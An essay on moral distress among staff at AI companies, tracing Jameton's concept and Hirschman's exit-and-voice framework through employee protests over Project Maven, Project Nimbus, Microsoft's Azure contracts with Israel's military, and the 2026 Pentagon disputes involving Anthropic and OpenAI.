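# Moral distress among staff at AI companies over military contracts, political donations and the direction of the field

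## What moral distress is and what staff can do about it

Moral distress is the strain people feel when they believe they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it very hard to do. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term in a 1984 book on nursing, and most research on it still concerns hospitals and care homes. Since 2018, staff at several companies that build artificial intelligence have described a similar experience. Some staff at Google, its research division Google DeepMind, and Microsoft have objected to work for armed forces. Objections at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have extended to political donations by the company's president. Some researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and at its rivals have come to think that their employer is racing towards systems nobody can control.

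Other staff at the same companies also have moral reasons for their views. Some support defence work, and some think a careful company does more good by being a leader in AI than by staying out of the field.

### Jameton's definition

In Jameton's core case of moral distress, a person is sure what ought to happen, but "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible to pursue the right course of action". In *Moral distress*, a review of how scholars have used the term, Brown and Solbakk (2026) stress that Jameton contrasted it with moral uncertainty and moral dilemmas. Under moral uncertainty, people do not know which principles apply. In a moral dilemma, two clear principles support incompatible actions.

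Epstein and Delgado, in *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, describe the case of an 82-year-old nursing-home resident with dementia who kicks and punches his caregivers, three of whom have needed emergency treatment. The nurses are confident that he needs mild sedation, but the doctors, who would have to prescribe it, see him only briefly and play down the problem. His wife, who decides on his behalf, refuses sedation, and the nurses feel trapped.

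External constraints such as hierarchy, hospital policy and pressure to cut costs can hold people back. So can internal ones, among which Epstein and Delgado include self-doubt, anxiety about conflict and fear of losing one's job. AI companies have both kinds. *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (וולמן, October 2026), a report for the Israeli site ynet, described DeepMind staff who feared that criticising military sales would damage their careers.

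According to *The moral significance of moral distress*, Jameton saw staff distress as a symptom of an organisation's moral failure, and reforming the organisation as the remedy. He also had a tactical reason for avoiding the word "dilemma". VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025) report in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* that he thought the word softened matters and drew criticism away from the colleagues and institutions that had stopped someone from acting well.

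Brown and Solbakk amend the definition because saying that someone "knows" the right thing implies that the person is right, yet a mistaken conviction feels the same as a correct one. They define moral distress as the experience of a moral "I must" colliding with an "I can't", and treat the correctness of the belief as a separate question. By their definition, an engineer can be morally distressed about a Pentagon contract whether or not the contract is wrong. An engineer who believes that democracies need the best available AI for their defence can also be morally distressed when their employer turns such a contract down.

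Moral distress differs from both ordinary disagreement at work and burnout. Someone who thinks the company has launched the wrong product is annoyed at losing an argument. Moral distress also requires believing that the outcome is morally wrong and that one is being made party to it, a belief philosophers discuss under the term "complicity". Burnout is exhaustion and detachment after prolonged strain, and people can burn out on work they admire. Moral distress and burnout often occur together, and Epstein and Delgado cite research that links moral distress to aspects of burnout and to thoughts of quitting.

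### Moral injury and moral residue

Moral injury is lasting harm from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's deepest values. The idea comes from military psychiatry. Jonathan Shay, who treated American veterans of the Vietnam War, noticed that they usually recovered from horror and grief unless someone had also violated their sense of what was right. *Defining Moral Injury* recounts that Shay later set three conditions: a betrayal of what's right, by someone with legitimate authority, when the stakes are high. The psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues focused more on acts that the person had committed, failed to prevent or witnessed. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury*, a study of soldiers, treats the two accounts as complementary. Many soldiers blame both their leaders, as in Shay's account, and themselves, as in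 Litz's.

Both kinds of blame could arise in an AI company. A researcher who joined because of a published promise, and then sees executives drop it, is in a situation similar to the one Shay describes. A researcher who trained the model in question is closer to the one Litz describes. But the high stakes Shay had in mind were those of combat, and *A MacIntyrean account of chronic moral injury* already stretches his conditions somewhat by applying them to badly managed workplaces.

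VanderWeele and colleagues define moral injury as moral distress that persists. They distinguish it from post-traumatic stress disorder, in which fear and re-experiencing an event are central. They tentatively propose a "moral injury disorder" for the most disabling cases, but say that considerable research would be needed to establish whether it should become a clinical category. For AI staff, then, moral distress describes what people report about themselves. It is not a diagnosis, and a resignation letter is not enough to make one.

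Moral distress can last longer than a bad week without becoming a lasting injury. *Moral distress*, a study of nursing staff in dementia care, quotes Jameton's 1993 distinction between initial distress, the frustration and anger of meeting an obstacle, and reactive distress, which people feel when they then fail to act on it. George Webster and Françoise Baylis later called the part that lingers moral residue, which they described as what people carry from times when they "seriously compromised" themselves or let others compromise them.

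Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric proposed in 2009 that distress rises during an episode and falls afterward, but never quite to zero. This residue builds up, so each new episode starts from a higher level. New episodes also remind people of earlier ones, and the feeling becomes "here we go again". Epstein and Delgado call this "crescendo effect" a preliminary model and say it can lead people to grow numb to the moral side of their work, object more forcefully, or burn out. The evidence is mixed. Two studies found more distress among clinicians with longer experience, but another did not.

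If the model carries over to AI companies, distress has to be considered across a series of contracts, because someone who resigns over the third disputed deal may be reacting to all three. *Adverse Moral Selection*, a 2026 paper on clinicians, adds that this literature has studied individuals and neglected how accumulated moral residue affects the workforce as a whole. An economist worked on a version of that problem half a century earlier.

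### Exit, voice and loyalty

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about what people do when a firm, party or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it by argument, petition, organising or refusal, which he called voice. Exit is quick and needs no one's agreement, but management learns only that somebody was unhappy and may have to guess why. People who use voice explain their complaint, but this takes time and effort and sometimes damages their standing.

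Loyalty, the third term, is the attachment that makes people put off leaving and try voice first. This is effective only while leaving remains possible, because managers can safely ignore someone who will never leave.

Hirschman's best-known example is the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The shippers most inclined to complain were the first to switch to lorries, and the state covered the lost revenue, so the managers faced neither the complaints nor the losses. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that people in charge can have an interest in "some limited opportunities for exit" for critics whose voice is uncomfortable.

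The possibility of exit can also make voice stronger. A manager who expects ten engineers to leave has a reason to hear them out that would not exist if they were unable to leave. The threat has to be believable, and it has to come before they leave, because they lose most of their leverage once they are gone. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later reconsideration of the book, predicts that leaders will respond to discontent when members can leave easily, and also when members cannot leave at all and so have every reason to act together. By this account, leaders are less likely to respond when leaving is possible but difficult.

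Hirschman also argues that people may value taking part in a protest for its own sake, which helps explain why AI staff sign petitions that will probably fail. He adds that some organisations produce effects nobody can escape by leaving. A former employee of an arms maker, for example, still lives in a world with its weapons, so the choice is between voice from inside and voice from outside. Joe Benton, who had led a research team at Anthropic, left in September 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He wanted to make sure from there that the public understood the risks, according to *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

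### The options, from quietest to most costly

Staff at AI companies have roughly nine things they can do, and many people try several in turn.

1. Ask a manager. This costs little and leaves little trace, and the manager can answer in private without committing the company to anything. The researcher Alex Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes taking objections to a Pentagon deal to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch.
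2. Post on internal message boards or mailing lists. Colleagues find out that they are not alone, which counts for something, since Epstein and Delgado describe isolation as part of moral distress. Management can see the names.
3. Sign a petition. Numbers make a complaint harder to dismiss as one person's scruple.
4. Draft policy. Staff write the rule they would like to see, such as a review procedure or a list of red lines, meaning uses the company will not support under any circumstances. It takes expertise, and somebody senior has to read the result. Turner wrote a framework that, by his account, went unevaluated.
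5. Refuse particular work. Some staff have sought a right to refuse, an agreed entitlement to decline work on moral grounds without penalty. Where none exists, refusal can look like insubordination, and a colleague may simply pick up the task.
6. Organise, in a union or a standing staff group. This is slow. Its advantage over a petition is that a recognised union can bargain and still be there for the next dispute.
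7. Go to a regulator or the press. Some reports of wrongdoing or danger are protected disclosures, for which the law forbids an employer to retaliate, but the protection depends on what the person reveals and to whom. Speaking openly about general risks is the milder form. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, has publicly put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 per cent or more, as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.
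8. Resign silently. The person's own part in the work ends. Management can file the departure under normal turnover.
9. Resign publicly. The departure now comes with reasons attached, and with risks to future employment. There may be legal risk as well if the person has signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticism of the company. A Google director who left over military contracts in June 2026 accused management of having lost its moral compass, according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.

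The order is rough because the same action carries different risks for different people. A junior engineer whose visa depends on the job may risk far more by signing a petition than a senior researcher with offers from rivals would by resigning.

### What is particular to frontier labs

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few people know how to train such models, and labs compete hard to hire those who do, which makes a threat to leave believable. 刘 reports that Josh Engels, a safety researcher who left DeepMind for METR in the same week as Benton, turned down jobs at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The threat is less useful to staff who object to the whole industry, since the best-paid alternatives are at companies doing much the same thing.

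Pay gives staff a reason not to resign. Labs pay much of it in shares, or in units that track the value of shares. Employees come to own these in instalments, a process called vesting that commonly takes four years, and forfeit whatever has not vested when they leave. For example, suppose an employee has a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years. If they resign after eighteen months, they keep $750,000 and give up $1.25 million. If the share price has tripled in the meantime, the forfeited part is worth $3.75 million. Companies often add new grants along the way, so employees may always have unvested pay to lose by leaving.

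Vesting therefore puts many staff in the position that *Taking Voice Seriously* identifies as the problem, where they can leave but leaving is expensive. Early employees are an exception, because their vested holdings may be large enough that they can afford to go. They are also often the people executives would have listened to if they had stayed.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. People who joined for such a reason are loyal in Hirschman's sense from the first day, so they will probably argue for longer before they leave, but they also have more reason to feel betrayed.

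The nurses in Epstein and Delgado's case could see their patient, but AI researchers may not know how their work is used. A researcher who improves a model's reasoning improves it for every customer at once, and the same model may mark homework and sort intelligence reports. Some of those uses are secret. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense, named Google among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. A researcher without clearance cannot check what happens on those networks, and has to go by contract wording, news reports and trust in management. Such a researcher may be certain about the principle but quite unsure about the facts, so Jameton's definition fits awkwardly. The secrecy also makes it hard for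 a company to reassure its staff, even when it has good grounds to.

### Three sources of concern

Military contracts have produced the longest-running disputes. Objectors fear that their work will help select targets or watch civilians, and doubt that the supplier can check how it is used. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over contracts already in force. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her concern with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Supporters answer that soldiers of democratic states should have good tools, and that elected governments, rather than software suppliers, should decide how to use them.

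Political spending by executives is a newer grievance. It centres on OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who has given to a super PAC that supports President Donald Trump. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The options above don't fit this case well because the money is the executive's own. Staff have no contract to amend and no task to refuse, though they may well feel that their work helped make his fortune.

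Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or damage on a comparable scale, including through loss of human control. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over this risk in a post on 9 September 2026 that set off a surge of public attention (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). Coxon told the BBC that people still working in the field were "genuinely frightened" (The News International, *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, 2026). According to Coxon, as reported by 刘, Anthropic understands the danger well and carries on because it expects its competitors to be less responsible. Those who favour faster development also argue that stronger AI could improve medicine and help researchers build better safety tools, and that an early halt might hand the lead to developers who accept fewer limits.

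## Protests at Google and Microsoft before 2026

The dispute over military work began at Google in early 2018, when staff objected to a contract for analysing drone video. By June the company had decided to let the contract lapse. Objectors at Google and Microsoft have since tried to repeat that result, mostly without success.

### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that applies machine learning to military intelligence. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, launched it in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. Work told a conference that three seven-person teams working constantly could get through about 15 per cent of it (Defense One, *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work*, 2018). Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, wanted Google more than any other supplier.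 He tried DeepMind and then Google Brain, another research group, without success, the journalist Katrina Manson told Hendrix (*Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, 2026). Google Cloud, which sells computing services, was looking for customers and agreed.

In September 2017, Google signed a military contract to build software that would flag cars, buildings and people in drone footage for an analyst. According to The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018), the aim was to help analysts target bombing strikes against Islamic State. A Google spokesperson said that the technology was "for non-offensive uses only". Both descriptions could fit the same software, because it did not fire weapons but an analyst could use a vehicle it flagged to choose a target. Staff and management disagreed about whether that made Google part of the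 strike.

Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. But in emails reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. Black also linked the project to a larger contract, apparently the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud deal worth $10 billion over ten years.

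The contract went through a Virginia firm, ECS Federal, under an agreement that barred press releases without mutual consent. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Black expected the news to get out anyway and suggested that Google announce it on its own terms, but the company never announced it.

Most staff outside the cloud division knew nothing about Maven for five months, according to Gulf Times' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts*. Questions began to spread on internal message boards in February 2018. Someone then described the project on an internal mailing list, and about a week later Conger and Cameron (2018) broke the story on the technology site Gizmodo in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*.

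### Refusal, petition and resignation

A group of Google engineers, whom colleagues came to call the Group of Nine, had already refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's and would have helped Google win sensitive government contracts. According to one account in Gulf Times, Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, listened to the engineers and postponed the feature. According to another, they only got its scope reduced. Current and former employees described the boycott as a catalyst for the Maven protests. It was less effective at stopping the feature, because the job was not very difficult and Google could easily have found other people to do it.

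Employees then petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Some 3,100 had signed by early April, and the total later passed 4,000, or about 5 per cent of full-time staff. They argued that even though Microsoft and Amazon did such work, Google was a special case because of its past, its "Don't Be Evil" motto and the billions of people who rely on its products (Common Dreams, 2018). They also argued that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties, in a passage that Software Ethics Casebook reproduces. A former Google employee said in Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* that the people who have to build these systems "feel morally complicit".

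A Google spokesman replied that most people had signed before the company could explain the project, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Some of them may well have misunderstood it. But Google had been able to explain it since September, and hundreds more people signed after the spokesman's reply.

By mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) recounts Gizmodo's reporting that their reasons ranged from the ethics of drone warfare to management's lack of openness. One had grown "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns. In Hirschman's terms, they turned to exit after voice seemed to have failed. Google gave in to the protests less than three weeks later.

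### How far staff pressure caused the decision

On 1 June Greene told a weekly meeting of cloud staff that Google would not seek a new Maven contract when the current one ended in March 2019. Three people told Gizmodo about the meeting. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes their account, in which Greene said Google would not choose Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company.

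This is good evidence, even at second hand, because Greene had little reason to exaggerate what the protesters had achieved. Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) noted that the contract was part of Greene's own push to sell cloud services to government. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), an article for the Arms Control Association, also calls the decision a response to internal protest.

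The "backlash" also included pressure from reporters and academics. Reporters had pursued the story for three months, and more than 700 academics had signed their own letter, as The Intercept (2018) reported. These pressures are hard to separate from those of the staff, since employees gave reporters much of their material. Without the staff, the story might have come out much later or not at all.

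The decision also cost Google fairly little. Google could let the contract run out, and Greene rejected calls to cancel it, writing in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that "Google Cloud honors its contracts" (Greene, 2018). Even the $250 million a year that Google had hoped for would have been less than a quarter of one per cent of parent company Alphabet's 2017 revenue of roughly $111 billion. The larger potential loss was greater access to Pentagon cloud work.

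Google executives later gave a milder account. Kent Walker, the senior vice president for global affairs, said in 2019 that the company had pressed "the reset button" while it worked out principles and review procedures. In FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*, Walker described leaving Maven as a decision about one contract that did not affect Google's general willingness to work with the military. Greene wrote that the company had seen the need for principles since it first considered Maven. Neither account explains why Google reconsidered only after its staff found out. Staff pressure was probably necessary, and it was probably sufficient because the contract was small and about to expire.

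In October 2018 Google also decided not to bid for JEDI. A spokesperson said that Google could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications (Fox Business, *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*). The Group of Nine may also have played a small part, because Gulf Times had reported in June that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without an air gap.

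### The 2018 AI principles

Google published its principles on 7 June 2018. Most of the document sets out general aims such as safety, privacy and avoiding unfair bias. The part that mattered to the protesters was a list of four things that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
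- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies built for ends that break broadly recognised rules of international law or human rights

Google also said in its principles that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The petitioners had wanted Google out of "the business of war", but they got a narrower ban on weapons, which depended on a product's principal purpose. It is unclear whether the ban covered Maven. Greene wrote that Google would complete its remaining Maven work in a way consistent with the principles, which suggests that management thought the two were compatible.

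Nobody outside Google could enforce the principles, and some employees soon thought the company was getting round them. The Intercept (2019) reported that one of the start-ups funded by Gradient Ventures, a Google investment fund, was helping the US Army analyse battlefield drone data. Employees, speaking anonymously for fear of reprisal, said this appeared to circumvent Google's commitment to vet and disclose such uses.

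### The Pentagon's reply

Robert Work, who had left the Pentagon by then, thought that Google's staff, in their moral objections, had considered the lives their work might take but not the lives it might save. He told the Defense One conference that it might save 500 American lives, or 500 lives of allies. Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) reports his examples of how the software could do this, by preventing terrorist attacks or stopping American forces from hitting the wrong target. Work also asked why the same employees did not object to Google's AI research centre in China, since he believed the Chinese military would use whatever came out of it.

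Other speakers at the conference disagreed with one another. Heather Roff, then at Cambridge University, said that counting "lives saved" hides the later effects of a technology, including its spread to other countries. Josh Marcuse, who directed a Pentagon advisory board on innovation, replied that democracies had to defend themselves against adversaries who would use AI. He also said that AI is dangerous and that the Pentagon wanted companies' help to use it safely. If he is right, losing the most scrupulous engineers would hurt the military most.

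Work's argument about China is weaker. It may show that some protesters were inconsistent, though an inconsistent person can still be right about Maven.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the director of Maven, blamed secrecy, telling a FedScoop audience that "wild stories" took the place of facts because neither Google nor the Pentagon had explained the project. He saw Maven as a project for detecting objects from above, never as a weapons project. He also said that some of the Google engineers on Maven had come to feel "a little bit ostracized" because colleagues criticised them for working with the military. These engineers may have been as sure of their duty as the petitioners were, and they also had the strain of losing the dispute.

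In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the strike. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that a member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This claim is hard to believe as stated. Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Google's algorithms also stayed in use through the end of the contract, and another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020. Google's departure may have delayed Maven, but nobody has shown that the delay was long enough to change what happened in Kabul.

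One Google engineer who had opposed Maven told Manson that people always claim such systems save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus answers that AI can spot civilians whom tired analysts miss, but that faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes, so the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

Maven continued. Cukor turned to the data company Palantir, which built the display on which officers now see the results. Manson told Hendrix that every US combatant command uses this system, and that officers have used it in the war with Iran. Manson thinks the campaigners' fears were well founded, because the Maven team was working from the start on putting AI aboard drones and perhaps missiles, which the public did not know. The protesters had ended their company's part in the programme, which could be enough for an engineer distressed at being made complicit, but did little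 for anyone who wanted the military to stop using AI to find targets.

### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

The next big campaign at Google opposed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Opposition grew after Israel's war in Gaza began in October 2023. Google said that Nimbus served government ministries and was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence.

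On 16 April 2024, employees in the group No Tech for Apartheid held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more in the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. The company said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption that kept colleagues from working, but the organisers said some had only been bystanders.

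The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* treats the dismissals as a sign that Google would remove employees who objected in public. But the Nimbus protesters had occupied an executive's office, which many employers would punish whatever the cause, while the Maven petitioners had signed a letter. Still, the sit-ins followed years of letters and meetings about Nimbus that had changed nothing, and staff who watched the dismissals could reasonably conclude that going further than a petition now risked dismissal.

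Dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the right of employees to act together over their working conditions. An earlier case gave them limited grounds for hope. In 2019 Google had fired several employees involved in organising, some of it against possible cloud sales to US immigration authorities. The board took up their case, and weeks of hearings followed. In March 2022 Google settled with six current and former employees (Reuters, *Google settles over firing of workers protesting immigration cloud deal*, 2022). The settlement, whose terms stayed secret, ended the trial while the two sides were still disputing whether the board could make Kent Walker testify. "There is no real recourse," said Kathryn Spiers, one of the fired engineers (Masmoudi, *Today's News & Commentary*, 2022). She argued that a company willing to fight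 in court can fire whomever it wants.

In July 2026, a former Google employee who had joined anti-Israel protests won the right to pursue part of a retaliation suit against the company but lost the rest, according to Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026).

### The DeepMind letter and the end of the weapons pledge

In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind staff, around 5 per cent of the division, signed an internal letter about Google's contracts with armed forces. Time magazine reported that August that the letter referred to Nimbus but was not about any particular conflict. The signatories argued that military work damaged DeepMind's standing as a leader in responsible AI and went against Google's own AI principles. They asked management to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off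 military access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent future military use. Google replied that it was complying with its principles, but several signatories told Time that they had received no meaningful answer.

The share of staff who signed was about the same as for Maven in 2018, so the proportion alone cannot explain the different result. But the DeepMind signatories were far fewer in number, and they had no expiring contract to oppose. DeepMind's models reached customers through Google Cloud, so meeting the letter's demands would have required Google to change how it sold its main AI products.

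Employees could quote Google's 2018 principles to management until February 2025, when the company replaced them with a shorter set that no longer listed applications it would not pursue. This removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited "a global competition" for AI leadership in a more complex geopolitical landscape, a passage that Memorandum quotes. They argued that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. In the new version, Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

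These are serious reasons, close to the ones Marcuse had given in 2018, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had since made them more persuasive to many people in the industry. They support doing more defence work, but they don't by themselves justify dropping a pledge against surveillance that breaks international norms, because a company could help to defend democracies and still keep that pledge.

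Until February 2025, Google employees who objected to a contract could argue that it broke the company's rules and ask for a review. After the rules changed that month, they had to argue that the rules themselves were wrong. By the end of 2025, Google's models were the first on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform, according to Memorandum. In April 2026 the company signed a classified contract that allows any lawful use.

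### Microsoft and No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft made the opposite decision from Google on one contract, but treated its protesters much as Google had. Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021, thinking it one of the "lesser evil" technology giants, and worked on Azure, its cloud service. Nasr later learned that the Israeli military was using Azure and Microsoft's AI tools during the war in Gaza. In *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, an In These Times article sympathetic to the protesters, Nasr describes having had no idea that the work contributed to the scenes from Gaza on social media. Unlike Maven's opponents, who had learned of a named project with a known purpose, Nasr had been maintaining general infrastructure.

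Nasr helped to start No Azure for Apartheid, a staff campaign to end Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military. In late October 2024 the group held a vigil on the company's campus near Seattle for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft dismissed Nasr by telephone the next day and also dismissed another organiser, Abdo Mohamed. It said it had followed internal policy. Two more employees lost their jobs after interrupting the company's fiftieth-anniversary events in April 2025. At least four others lost theirs after an encampment and a sit-in at the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that August.

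According to Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings*, a labour board attorney concluded that Microsoft had lawfully fired two people who organised a Gaza protest at its headquarters, because the protest was not clearly enough connected to their work. Nasr thought the connection was clear and objected to it on moral grounds, but the attorney was applying a legal test about employment, which a sense of complicity does not satisfy.

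In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence so far that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it acknowledged it could not see what customers did on their own servers. On 6 August the Guardian and two partner outlets in Israel reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Nine days later Microsoft opened a new review. On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence to support parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms of service already forbade mass surveillance of civilians.

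The timing suggests that press reporting prompted the withdrawal. Staff had campaigned for more than a year without getting any contract cut, but Microsoft acted within weeks once reporters produced specific evidence. Smith publicly credited the Guardian and explained that its reporters had drawn on information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. His account is not conclusive, because he had an obvious reason not to credit people who had just occupied his office. The Guardian had also relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people inside the company, so some employees did help bring about the withdrawal by passing on information. The public protests may have made the report harder for Microsoft to ignore, but their effect cannot be measured because the largest of them took place while the review was already under way.

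The result was narrow, because Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military and the Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Even so, Microsoft had a written rule against a specific use and enforced it against a government customer when evidence emerged. Google had deleted its pledge on surveillance seven months earlier.

### Why 2018 was hard to repeat

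Money is the most common explanation for Google's change in position since Maven. The Next Web argues that Google could leave Maven because its business did not depend on military contracts, whereas the market for classified AI is now worth tens of billions of dollars. This is true but incomplete, because Google still earns most of its income elsewhere. Its strategy has probably changed more than its dependence on military income. Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract after 2018, as The Next Web notes in another article, and giving up one military deal would now put others at risk.

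In 2018 the petitioners could dismiss the point about Microsoft and Amazon by saying that Google was different. By 2026 most of Google's main rivals had accepted similar Pentagon terms, and the government had penalised Anthropic for refusing them. A manager can now tell staff that refusing would hurt the company and that the military would still have much the same technology. Maven's later history supports at least the second claim.

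It has also become harder for staff to find one another. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google afterwards closed its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists, through which people had first learned about the contract (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Laura Nolan also said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees across the industry, and that executives hoped AI might replace some of them. This applies less to the researchers who train the most capable models. Their threat to leave may be stronger than anything the Maven petitioners had, but there are fewer of them.

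According to Manson, many firms now tell staff that government work happens in one department and that anyone who dislikes it can work in another, an arrangement that has "satisfied some and not others". That arrangement would have suited many of the people who opposed Maven, which had its own engineers and its own code. A researcher who improves Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, has no such department to move to, because the military uses the same model as everyone else.

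## OpenAI's Pentagon contract, February and March 2026

On 27 February 2026 the US government cut ties with Anthropic because the company would not drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. That evening OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and said it had kept the same limits. Hundreds of staff at OpenAI and Google had just urged their employers to refuse the same demands Anthropic had. OpenAI's executives said they shared the principle, so the dispute was over whether the contract upheld it.

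### Anthropic's own defence work

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI signed similar agreements that month. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to contract documents reported in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

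Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but set two red lines: no mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic relied on the contract alone to enforce these limits, because it could not see what the military did with Claude.

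The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. An engineer who opposes any part in killing would have reason to object to working at Anthropic. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, called the company's limits "a bare minimum of responsible conduct" in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

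The reasons for the two limits also differed. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, an objection that could lapse as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, a problem that better models would make worse.

### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "any lawful use", a contract standard that lets a government customer use an AI system for any legal purpose, with no further restrictions from the supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put the standard into every Pentagon contract for AI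 services.

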